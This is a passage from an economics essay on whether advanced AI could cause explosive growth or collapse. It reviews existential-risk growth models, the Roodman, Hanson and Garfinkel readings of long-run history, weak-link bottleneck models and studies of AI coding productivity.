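Climate change works slowly by comparison. Heat lowers crop yields and makes outdoor work dangerous, while rising seas and storms force people to spend money on protection and repair. Current policies point to nearly 3°C of warming by 2100, and published estimates of the loss from that much warming range from a few percent of output to more than a fifth. If the loss built up over 75 years and left output in 2100 25% lower than it would otherwise have been, yearly growth would have been about 0.4 percentage points lower. Even a loss of half would lower yearly growth by only about 0.9 points. Either loss would be terrible, but neither would happen fast enough to count as a table-flip.

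A sharp break would need something more sudden, such as harvest failures in several major farming regions in the same year, or a war over water or migration. It could also come from warming far above 3°C if the climate proved more sensitive than expected. Scientists have good evidence for warming and its damage to crops and health, but much weaker evidence on how societies would respond to 6°C or more. Climate change seems more dangerous as an added strain on a world facing other disasters than as the sole cause of a collapse.

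### Would survivors rebuild?

Philosophers concerned with the distant future ask whether humanity would ever recover an industrial civilization after a catastrophe. Growth in the lifetimes of people now alive depends on whether that recovery would happen within decades.

In a 2020 analysis for the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez examined disasters that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people, the last of which would leave about 800,000 survivors. She thought extinction was unlikely in every case, though she was less sure about the most extreme one. She reasoned that survivors would be scattered over many places, and that stored food and fuel would last so few people long enough for many of them to learn to farm.

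The philosopher William MacAskill reaches a similar view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). A disaster that killed 99% of people would still leave about 80 million, with libraries, tools and working machines to copy. Domesticated crops would survive too, so nobody would have to repeat the thousands of years of breeding that produced them. He also points to Hiroshima, where survivors restored basic services within days or weeks and the population recovered in little more than a decade. But Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, so its recovery is weaker evidence that the world could rebuild after a global disaster.

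MacAskill himself worries about fuel. Britain industrialised with coal near the surface, and people have since burned much of the coal and oil that is easiest to reach. Without modern drilling equipment, survivors might struggle to power a second industrial revolution. But they could salvage refined metal from ruined cities, use hydroelectric power, which needs no fuel, and make iron with charcoal, as Brazil still does for some of its iron. Scarcer fossil fuels would probably slow rebuilding greatly without making it impossible.

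The effect of losing institutions is harder to assess. Modern production depends on courts, banks, professional training and an expectation that strangers will keep agreements. After the Second World War, West Germany had people who remembered how these worked, and occupying armies kept order while they were restored. If rebuilding took several generations, the last people who remembered them would die before it was finished, and books would not preserve much of their practical skill.

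Repeated shocks may be the best reason for pessimism, because there are historical examples. Brewminate's *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* argues that Europe's population might have recovered in a generation or two if the plague had struck only once, and that the lasting damage came from its return. South Korea's large permanent loss followed two wars within a decade. A nuclear war might likewise be followed by epidemics among hungry people, and then more fighting over what remained. Rodriguez and MacAskill make a good case that humanity would survive most disasters and probably rebuild eventually, but their case doesn't imply a return to the old path within 35 years.

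### Growth as a cause and a protection

The same technological progress that has made people richer has also produced nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI. Naudé compares growth since the Industrial Revolution to a cancer that grows until it kills its host, and suggests that industrial revolutions destroy most civilizations that have them. His estimate that 900 years remain comes from the Doomsday Argument, a method of predicting how long something will last from how long it has already lasted. The cancer comparison doesn't explain how growth would destroy a civilization, and Naudé acknowledges that the paper is speculative.

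Faster growth might instead make survival more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a hazard rate, which is the chance per year of an existential catastrophe. If X is the sum of the hazard rates over all future years, then

probability of long-term survival = e^(−X)

Indefinite survival is possible only if X is finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero eventually. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, faster progress lowers X because it shortens the time spent at each level, including the dangerous ones. Suppose the hazard is 0.2% a year for the next century and zero after that, because better technology has made the world safe. X is then 0.2, and the chance of survival is 82%. If progress were twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 50 years and the chance of survival would rise to 90%. If progress stopped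 today, the hazard would stay at 0.2% a year for ever, and the chance of surviving a thousand years would be 14%.

By the same reasoning, a collapse from which people recover would do additional harm. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would then have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons and the other dangers of the past century again.

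In their model, the hazard can eventually fall because people choose more safety as they get richer. Technology would allow consumption of A, but society consumes only a fraction x of that and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard is proportional to A^α · x^β, with β larger than α. Take α = 1 and β = 2. If technology improves fourfold and society halves x, the hazard stays the same and consumption still doubles. By cutting x somewhat further, a richer society can lower the hazard and still consume more than before. Risk may then rise at first and fall later, as some kinds of pollution have done in countries that grew rich.

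Trammell and Aschenbrenner make clear that the conclusion depends on all technologies advancing together. If AI speeds up the design of pathogens before it speeds up vaccines, faster progress could raise the total risk. They also consider dangers that come from developing a new technology rather than from living with it. If each new technology is a single gamble with fixed odds, taking the gambles sooner doesn't change the total risk, while stopping avoids the ones that remain. If haste worsens the odds, acceleration is harmful. Loss of control over AI looks more like this sort of danger, because developers who rush have less time to test each system before they build the next.

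Rivalry is another difficulty. A commenter in a forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that governments build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. The history of nuclear arms supports this, since some of the world's richest countries built the largest arsenals. Wealth helps most when safety is held back because it is expensive, as with monitoring for new diseases, and least when rivals distrust each other.

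In an earlier version of the work, Aschenbrenner found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas would therefore threaten safety as well as income.

In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, and that this rate may easily be high. This is a good argument against treating stagnation as safe in a world that already has nuclear weapons, but a weaker one for welcoming growth of 30% a year, because safety measures also take time. If a law or a vaccine factory took five years to put in place, the economy would have nearly quadrupled by then.

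## Does the historical record point to acceleration?

World output has never grown by 30% a year, but before the late 19th century it had never grown by 2% a year either. An AI-driven explosion in growth would break the firmly established pattern of the last 150 years, but it might fit a longer trend of acceleration, because growth today is hundreds of times faster than when farming began about 12,000 years ago. People who take the longer view tend to ask for less evidence before they believe a forecast of explosive growth, so it matters whether the long acceleration is real and what shape it took.

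### World output since 10,000 BC

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman's technical paper behind *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, presents one of the most detailed series. The growth rates in the table are calculated from his estimates of output in 1990 dollars.

| Period | Output at the end | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
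| 10,000–5000 BC | $2 billion | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000–1000 BC | $22 billion | 0.06% | 1,200 years |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | $78 billion | 0.13% | 550 years |
| AD 1–1000 | $120 billion | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | $274 billion | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1500–1700 | $397 billion | 0.19% | 370 years |
| 1700–1820 | $741 billion | 0.5% | 130 years |
| 1820–1870 | $1.1 trillion | 0.8% | 80 years |
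| 1870–1913 | $2.8 trillion | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | $5.3 trillion | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1973 | $16 trillion | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–2019 | $74 trillion | 3.4% | 21 years |

Growth did not speed up in every period. It was slower in the first thousand years AD than in the thousand years before, and it has been slower since 1973 than in the quarter-century after 1950.

The early figures are population estimates multiplied by income estimates. For population up to 1400, Roodman used a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Scholars base such estimates on evidence like ancient censuses and the number of people a given kind of farming could feed. In a passage that Roodman quotes, McEvedy and Jones half-jokingly admit that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

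For income in 10,000 BC, Roodman used $400 a year, which the economic historian Angus Maddison considered bare subsistence. Four million people at $400 each gives $1.6 billion. Maddison also estimated income for AD 1, AD 1000 and the years from 1500 onwards, and Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. That assumption makes average income fall slightly across the Black Death, although historians think it rose in Europe. The error has little effect on the long-run pattern, because the top half of the table mainly reflects population, which grew about 110-fold between 10,000 BC and 1500 while average income rose by little more than half.

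### Kremer's model

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a simple reason why population growth should speed up. He assumed that technology determines how many people the land can feed, and that population rises until income is back at subsistence. Population then grows only as fast as technology improves. He also assumed that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, which everyone else can copy, so technology improves twice as fast in a world with twice as many people. Together, these assumptions give:

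growth rate of population = k × population

where k is a constant. If 100 million people grow by 0.04% a year, 200 million grow by 0.08%.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population going back to 1 million BC. If growth is proportional to population, the exponent on population in a fitted curve should be 1. Roodman cites two of Kremer's estimates, 1.03 and 1.22. The second uses data that stop in 1960, just before birth rates began falling around the world.

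Kremer's other test depends less on ancient population figures. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from one another. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have ended up with better technology and more people per square kilometre. By about 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had about five people per square kilometre, the Americas had less than half a person, and Australia had about 0.03. Tasmania had some of the simplest tools known, and the few people on nearby Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

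The ranking fits the theory well, but there are only five regions, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate. The comparison supports the claim that large, connected populations innovate more, but gives much weaker support to a smooth acceleration, because it compares the regions only at the end of their separation. Roodman considered fitting a separate curve to each region, but found the figures for the Americas and Africa too few and too uncertain.

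The curve also has a poor record as a forecast. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of population figures and extended it until population became infinite, in November 2026. Population stopped following the curve within a decade. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

### Roodman's model

Roodman applied the idea to output, which he considers a better guide than population to how much a society can innovate, and he allowed for chance. In simplified form, his equation is:

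growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is world output, s is a positive constant, and δ is a small yearly loss from tools wearing out and people forgetting skills. The exponent B has the same role as ε in the ideas loop, so growth accelerates if B is positive. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half.

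Shocks have lasting effects in this model because a smaller economy grows more slowly. A plague therefore slows later growth, and a lucky invention speeds it up. Roodman simulated thousands of histories starting from 10,000 BC and plotted 20 of them separately. In one of the 20, output exploded by 3000 BC, and in others it still had not by AD 5000. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

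Starting from 2019, David Roodman's model of economic growth gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson reports that the model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043. Assuming its equation is correct, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. The equation is vastly more likely than that to be wrong, so none of these numbers is a sensible probability for the real world.

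Roodman's median date moves to 2073 if he uses yearly figures after 1950 instead of one per decade, and to 2041 if he keeps the decade figures but starts in 1 million BC. Raising or lowering the early output figures, by up to a factor of 2.7 for the oldest, leaves it between 2043 and 2050. But that test shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so it doesn't show what would happen if some were too high and others too low.

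Roodman also tested how well the model predicted each new figure from the earlier ones. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. All the figures since 1990 have been unusually low. The fitted formula implies growth of about 2.5% a year for the 1960s, when the actual rate was 5%, and about 7% by 2019, double the actual rate.

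This mismatch damages the curve more than the theory. Davidson argues that the same theory predicts growth would stop accelerating once falling birth rates had broken the loop. But then extending the curve to 2047 is justified only if something, such as AI, restores the loop. The forecast then depends on AI, and the long history can't show whether or when suitable AI will arrive.

Roodman posted the technical paper to a research archive in May 2026, but its text dates from 2020 and its data stop in 2019, so 2047 is not a new estimate. The years since 2019 provide a modest check. Without shocks, his formula would have made world output about two-thirds larger by 2026. Output actually grew by only about a fifth, or around 3% a year. This shortfall is within the range of the model's shocks, but it extends a run of low results that was already decades long.

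Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He points out that the model assumes that new ideas spread instantly and ignores how people would respond to rapid change. When he added natural resources that production uses up, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed almost at once. The instability he sees in long-run growth could therefore cause a table-flip in either direction. When he starts the model in 1 million BC, it gives a 98% chance that the economy never takes off. Either humanity was very lucky or the model leaves out something important, and Roodman accepts that it is surely incomplete.

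### Hanson's growth modes

In 2000, Robin Hanson fitted a different pattern to much the same history. In his account, growth is steady for a long time and then jumps to a much faster steady rate. He calls each period of steady growth a growth mode.

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 909 years | about 250 times |
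| Industry | about 6.3 years | about 140 times |

Hanson's doubling time for the industrial mode looks too short, since even between 1950 and 1973 output took 14 years to double. His fit treats the industrial mode as still accelerating. His data, mainly from the economist Brad DeLong, also include an extra fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied products.

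If another jump sped up growth by a similar factor, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Starting from a doubling time of 15 years, which is closer to recent experience, gives three to five weeks instead. In *A note on historical economic growth* (2021), Karnofsky quotes Hanson's conclusion that a mode with a doubling time of about two weeks or less could begin within the next century. Hanson also considers a "slow" mode that doubles output every two years. Twenty doublings, more than in any earlier mode, would make the economy a million times larger in forty years.

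This forecast rests on two jumps with similar ratios, which are too few to establish a rule, and Hanson has no mechanism that would make the third resemble them. In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman says he has seen no simple set of equations that produces growth in episodes. He also says that repeating Hanson's pattern leads back to infinity, because each new mode would arrive sooner and grow faster than the last.

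### Garfinkel's critique

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, questioned whether the early data can support either pattern. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he found very little evidence that growth had accelerated smoothly since the start of farming. He traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He concluded that a one-off rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as smooth acceleration.

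An error in a single population estimate could remove the early acceleration. In Roodman's data, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.064% a year from then until 1500. If the true population in AD 1 was 50% higher than the estimate, the rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, so growth slows slightly instead. An error of this size is possible, since Roodman uses a margin of 75% either way for that date.

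Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence, including radiocarbon studies that estimate a period's population from the number of dated remains. The best-grounded data were, if anything, slightly at odds with smooth acceleration, but he didn't claim to have established another pattern. He thinks the most likely alternative is that growth before the modern era was irregular, with some rough upper limit on its speed.

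In his reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. He was less willing to trust the radiocarbon counts, because people who change how they live also leave different remains. He defended acceleration mainly by pointing to the period after 1500, where the data are better and growth clearly sped up over several centuries. British figures from Maddison's successors support him. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* used them to calculate that the population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. Much of this acceleration came before steam power could have mattered.

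A sudden change in one part of the world economy can produce a gradual rise in world growth. Suppose a small region suddenly starts growing 2% a year while the rest of the world barely grows. When the region produces 5% of world output, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to world growth, and its contribution rises slowly as its share does. A comment in the same discussion applies this to AI. If an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it might add 5 percentage points to world growth by the time it made up a tenth of output, and 10 points a year or two later. World growth would accelerate even though the automated part had grown at a constant rate.

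On a separate point, Roodman replied that much of Garfinkel's critique tests whether growth rises in exact proportion to output (B = 1), while the formula reaches infinity with any positive B. That is correct, but the early data are too poor to show whether B was above zero before 1500. Roodman also finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that those episodes are over.

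| Reading of the record | What happened | What it implies for the next hundred years |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth acceleration (Roodman) | Growth rises with the size of the economy | 30% growth by about 2043, then a limit or a crash |
| Growth modes (Hanson) | Two jumps between steady rates | Steady growth, then perhaps a jump to doubling in weeks |
| One industrial rise (Garfinkel) | No clear trend until modern times, then a single rise | No particular reason to expect another rise |

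On the evidence from before 1500, it would be hard to justify ranking these readings with any confidence.

The better data since then count against Roodman's curve, because growth has not kept rising with output. They also fit poorly with a sudden worldwide jump, but they are consistent with one that began in a few places and spread.

### The Industrial Revolution as a precedent

All three readings include the Industrial Revolution, which makes it the most reliable precedent for a large change in growth. It shows that much faster growth can follow a long period of slow growth. At the growth rate of 1500 to 1700, world output would have taken almost four centuries to double. It actually doubled in well under two centuries, and later in a few decades.

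Erdil and Besiroglu compare a tenfold speed-up from AI with the effect of the Industrial Revolution. The two are similar in size, since world growth rose from 0.19% a year between 1500 and 1700 to 2.1% between 1870 and 1913, a little over ten times as fast. But that change took around two centuries. Since 1500, the growth rate has never tripled from one period to the next, and each of those periods lasted decades.

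The record therefore contains no upward table-flip. Transitions may speed up as growth does, since new methods spread faster in a world with telephones and container ships than in one with sailing ships. Hanson's pattern suggests this, but the only well-measured transition can't confirm it.

### How much of Karnofsky's case survives

Karnofsky's best guess is that the historical record fits smooth acceleration reasonably but ambiguously, though he is far from confident. If better data ruled it out, he would lose the projection that the economy is on course for infinite output this century. He thinks a good replacement model would probably still show a substantial chance of explosive growth. His main candidate is Hanson's growth modes, though he concedes that they need not follow a regular pattern.

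His theoretical argument would survive, because it concerns what would happen if AI could do the work of researchers and doesn't depend on how growth behaved in the Bronze Age. He accepts that it would be somewhat weaker without a historical example of the same feedback loop. He also uses history to answer people who say that a forecast of transformative AI must meet a very high burden of proof because it would break a pattern of constant growth. To answer them, he only needs to show that growth has changed greatly before, which would be true whether it accelerated or passed through a series of modes.

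He is right about the burden of proof, and even the single industrial rise in Garfinkel's reading shows that growth need not stay constant. His case for the replacement projection is weaker. If Garfinkel's reading is correct, there is no series of jumps to extend, and any estimate of the chance of explosive growth must rest almost entirely on evidence about AI and the economy that would use it.

The number of precedents depends on how one reads the historical record. Hanson counts two changes of growth mode, Garfinkel's alternative has one clear change, and Roodman's model has none, only a single process with shocks. Even two would be too few to estimate how often such changes happen or how large the next one would be.

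## Would bottlenecks hold an AI economy back?

If history cannot settle how likely explosive growth is, the answer depends largely on how an economy with advanced AI would work. Many economists expect the work that AI can't speed up, which they call a bottleneck or weak link, to hold back everything else. Most people in the debate accept that weak links exist, but they disagree about whether these would keep growth near 2% a year or only stop it short of 30%, and about how long any particular link would stay weak.

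### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why some services keep getting more expensive. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as it did two hundred years ago, while a factory worker now produces many times as much per hour. But musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or fewer people would become musicians. Concerts therefore get more expensive compared with factory goods, and so do nursing, teaching and haircuts. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

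Bottlenecks slow growth because an industry adds to total growth in proportion to its share of spending. As factory goods get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so further progress in factories adds less to total growth.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019. In their model, machines take over more tasks every year, but what they produce becomes so cheap that its share of spending need not rise. Growth can then stay constant even when machines do nearly all the work. In a passage that FAI quotes, they add that the same effect could prevent explosive growth when AI automates research. But according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the 2019 model still allows explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

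In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones uses computers to illustrate bottlenecks. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. Computers do calculations at almost no cost, but someone still has to decide which calculations are worth doing.

### A worked example

Suppose AI takes over 80% of the work in an economy, measured by what it costs today, and people keep the other 20%. Let X be how many times as much of the automated work gets done, and let today's output be 1. A simple way to combine the two is:

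Y = 1 / (0.8/X + 0.2)

A ten-hour job shows how the formula works. If a machine does eight hours of the work ten times as fast, that part takes 48 minutes. The whole job then takes 2.8 hours, so about 3.6 times as many jobs get done in the same time.

| Automated work (X) | Output (Y) | Share of spending that goes to automated work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 29% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 4% |
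| No limit | 5 | 0% |

The last column shows Baumol's cost disease. Once automated work has grown a hundredfold, it accounts for only 4% of spending, and increasing it further adds almost nothing to output.

A ceiling of 5 still leaves room for a very large change. If output rose 3.6 times within ten years, growth would average almost 14% a year. An economy that would otherwise have grown 3% a year would end the decade about 2.7 times as large as on its old path, enough to pass the size and speed tests for a table-flip. Growth would then drop because there would be little left to gain.

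The ceiling also rises if AI takes over part of the remaining human work. With a human share of 10%, output could rise tenfold, and with 1% it could rise a hundredfold. With no human share, the formula has no ceiling. Once automated work is practically free, output doubles each time the human share halves. Halving the share every 35 years would give 2% annual growth, and halving it every 2.6 years would give 30%.

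The result depends heavily on how easily an economy can replace one kind of work with another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0.5 in the formula. At zero, every product needs its tasks in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, a large enough supply of one task can make up for a shortage of another. The next table repeats the example with other values of σ.

| σ | Output when X is 10 | Output when X is 100 | Ceiling |
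|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5.4 | 19 | 125 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 40 | none |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Published estimates range from well below 1 to above 1, and they come from economies where no kind of work had suddenly become a hundred times more plentiful than the rest.

The formula also holds the amount of non-automated work fixed, although people who lost automated jobs could move into it. If they all moved and were as good at the work as the people already there, five times as many people would do it and the ceiling would rise from 5 to 25. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for partial automation makes this assumption, which is why its results are so much larger. The real ceiling is probably between 5 and 25, since a software engineer can't quickly become a nurse.

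In their examples, Jones and Tonetti hold the remaining work fixed. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so an infinite supply of everything software now does would raise output by 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. They then suppose that AI does half of all paid human work, worth a third of output, with infinite productivity. With σ at 0.3, output rises by about 19% (their draft gives 18%). If the displaced workers all moved into the remaining human jobs, the same formula would give about 48%. That would be a historic gain, but it would happen only once and is too small for a table-flip.

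### How quickly could human work shrink?

These examples freeze the set of automated tasks, whereas the main model in Jones and Tonetti lets it grow. To estimate how fast it has grown, they used a research tool built on ChatGPT to list tasks that American industries have long needed and rate how far machines had taken over each one. By this count, people's share of the tasks in private business fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, or by about 1.7% a year, and machines did the rest.

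Most of the growth since 1950 seems to have depended on businesses automating new tasks. If they had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened. On this account, economies grow by removing one bottleneck after another.

When the shares of income going to labour and capital are steady, the model reduces to a rough rule:

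growth in output per person ≈ 0.5% + 1.43 × the yearly shrinkage of people's share of tasks

The 0.5% is an assumed rate at which people get better at their work, and 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ) when σ is 0.3. People's share has shrunk by 1.7% a year since 1950. At that rate the rule gives growth of just under 3%, and a drag from other causes brings that closer to the 2% America has had. For growth to reach 30%, people's share would have to shrink by about 21% a year, roughly twelve times as fast.

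Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the first, all machines keep improving at the rate they have in business generally. Growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

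The faster future includes a table-flip, despite the paper's subtitle, *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*. Income rises from about 2.4 times its old trend in 2040 to 7.4 times in 2050. But this simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual US rate, so its dates are probably too early even if its mechanism is right.

A small change in one estimate would make growth in this model eventually explode. The explosion occurs if the right-hand side of the rule exceeds the growth rate of total output, which starts at about 3%. That happens when people's share of tasks shrinks by more than about 1.75% a year. The estimate for the past is 1.7%, and it comes from a chatbot's judgement of seventy years of work, which could easily be wrong by more than 0.05 percentage points. Crossing the threshold would make little difference for decades, though, because growth accelerates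 very slowly near it.

The two camps disagree about whether the past pace of automation is a good guide to the future. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay on an earlier draft, attributes most of their disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. A reply to Jones, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than he assumes. It puts growth in his fastest scenario at 13% in that year, compared with 9.6% in the March draft.

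The historical rate of automation may not apply to AI. A combine harvester could do only one job, but a system that learned new work as a person does could move to whichever task was scarcest. The scarcest tasks would also be the best paid, so developers would have most to gain by automating them. This is a good reason to expect faster automation, but it assumes AI that can handle physical and personal work. Jones and Tonetti doubt that machines will soon comfort a confused patient with dementia, rewire an old building or run a kindergarten. If 5% of tasks always needed people, automating the rest could multiply output by up to 20 if σ is 0.5, or by up to 3.6 if σ is 0.3. Tasks that always need people would therefore prevent endless acceleration, but output could still rise enough for a table-flip.

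Weak links also affect the risk of collapse. In the working-paper version of his essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that they could delay the gains from AI while making its dangers arrive sooner. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would not speed up growth much, but someone could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Breaking one link may be enough to do great damage, even though raising output requires strengthening nearly all of them.

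### Experiments, power, factories, rules and customers

Some limits would remain even if AI could do every human task. Experiments take time because cells, patients and materials don't react faster when the researcher thinks faster. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but testing and approval took until December. The case is also evidence that such delays can be shortened, since vaccines had usually taken many years. Governments and companies saved most of that time by running stages at the same time and building factories before the results were in.

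A delay of this kind need not lower growth permanently. If AI doubled the number of promising drugs entering trials, twice as many could emerge from them some years later. Delays slow a feedback loop more, because each round has to wait for the last. But if every round of research and building took five years and doubled output, growth would still be about 15% a year. The time experiments take is therefore a better reason to expect a later or slower explosion than to expect 2% growth.

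Electricity could run short sooner. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and if their use doubled every year, they would need nearly all of it within about six years. China, the largest recent example of rapid construction, raised its electricity output about sevenfold between 2000 and 2024, or by 8% to 9% a year. If the world matched that, economic growth of 30% a year would still require economic output per unit of electricity to rise by about 19% a year. More efficient chips and software could provide part of that increase, and solar panels can be installed faster than most power stations can be built. But energy looks like a serious obstacle to explosive growth, and a much smaller one to growth of 10% a year.

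Chip factories raise a similar problem. An advanced plant takes roughly three years to build, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns. If each three-year round of construction doubled the world's capacity, the supply of chips would grow 26% a year. Better software would get more work out of each chip, and factories could switch lines from phone and laptop chips to AI chips. Eventually robots might build the plants faster. None of this would help much in the first few years, when a shortage would push up the price of AI labour.

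Regulation can reserve a share of work for people even when technology no longer requires it. In the worked example, with σ at 0.5 and automated work ten times as plentiful, keeping output below twice its old path would take rules that reserve about 44% of all work for people. With σ at 0.3, about a fifth would be enough. Health care and education alone make up roughly a quarter of the American economy, so the lower figure isn't far-fetched. A government could slow growth just by requiring human doctors and teachers. It is harder to say whether such rules would last once other countries had dropped them.

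FAI argues that customers could be the bottleneck. AI can replace workers, but people remain the final buyers, and even a rich car collector has only 24 hours in a day to use the cars. If owners of capital spent everything on more capital, they would end up with the equivalent of China's empty cities. Customers may also want a person to do work that a machine could do. Machines can already pour coffee, yet cafés in Washington pay baristas over $17 an hour.

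The argument that a shortage of wants would prevent a table-flip is not very convincing. Average output per person in the world is between a sixth and a quarter of the American level, depending on how one compares prices. Raising everyone to the American level would multiply world output at least fourfold, even if nobody wanted more than Americans buy now. It is less clear whether poorer people would get the money to buy that output. If nearly all the gains went to a few owners, investment could keep demand high for some years, but FAI's objection would grow stronger as the new factories' output had to be sold. A preference for services provided by people could also slow growth through the mechanism Baumol described, as those services took up a rising share of spending.

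### What AI has done to software output

Software is currently the best place to look for weak links, because developers adopted AI early and the steps from writing code to publishing a product leave detailed records. These records include commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests (requests for colleagues to review and accept changes), and releases (packaged versions for others to use).

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows developers' output after they adopted each of three successive kinds of tool: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

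| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the gain disappears between writing and publishing. Demirer and colleagues calculate that this pattern fits an elasticity of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort that follows it, slightly below the value Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps had risen across four app marketplaces, sharply in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them.

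This is the clearest evidence so far that weak links are more than a theory, but it has limits. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so this was not a randomised experiment, although the researchers matched developers carefully and checked for earlier differences. A release can contain one improvement or fifty, so counting releases may miss some of the gain. The usage data cover little of the software that companies write for themselves. They may also reflect how little spare time people have for new apps, which would make customers the bottleneck instead of programmers.

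*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software firm, whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using it. To allow for general trends, they compared these changes with those of colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed.

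The firm's output had nearly doubled by the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice, reaching double its original level after roughly nine months. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were larger than before, and more of them added features or fixed bugs, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

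Work then piled up in code review. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved them without comment. The firm eased the shortage of reviewers with more AI, and within months automated review covered more changes than human review. Corrections after merging and reversals of faulty changes stayed flat. The study by He and colleagues also lacked random assignment, and they regard the firm as an unusually favourable case because it gave staff unlimited access to AI tools. The gains were mostly in newer code, with almost none in old systems.

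This case partly supports both sides. Review became a weak link, as economists would expect, but the firm automated much of it in less than a year, far faster than the historical pace of automation. The firm may not learn whether the new checks are as good as the old ones until a hidden fault causes trouble. Merging more code also doesn't necessarily bring in more income, so the firm may have moved its bottleneck to a later stage without selling much more.

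Wider measures show smaller effects. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a study of 160,000 developers which estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that this raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. This average includes light users and people who don't use AI, so it doesn't contradict the larger gains among adopters. But it does show that the share of code AI writes is a misleading measure of how much more gets done.

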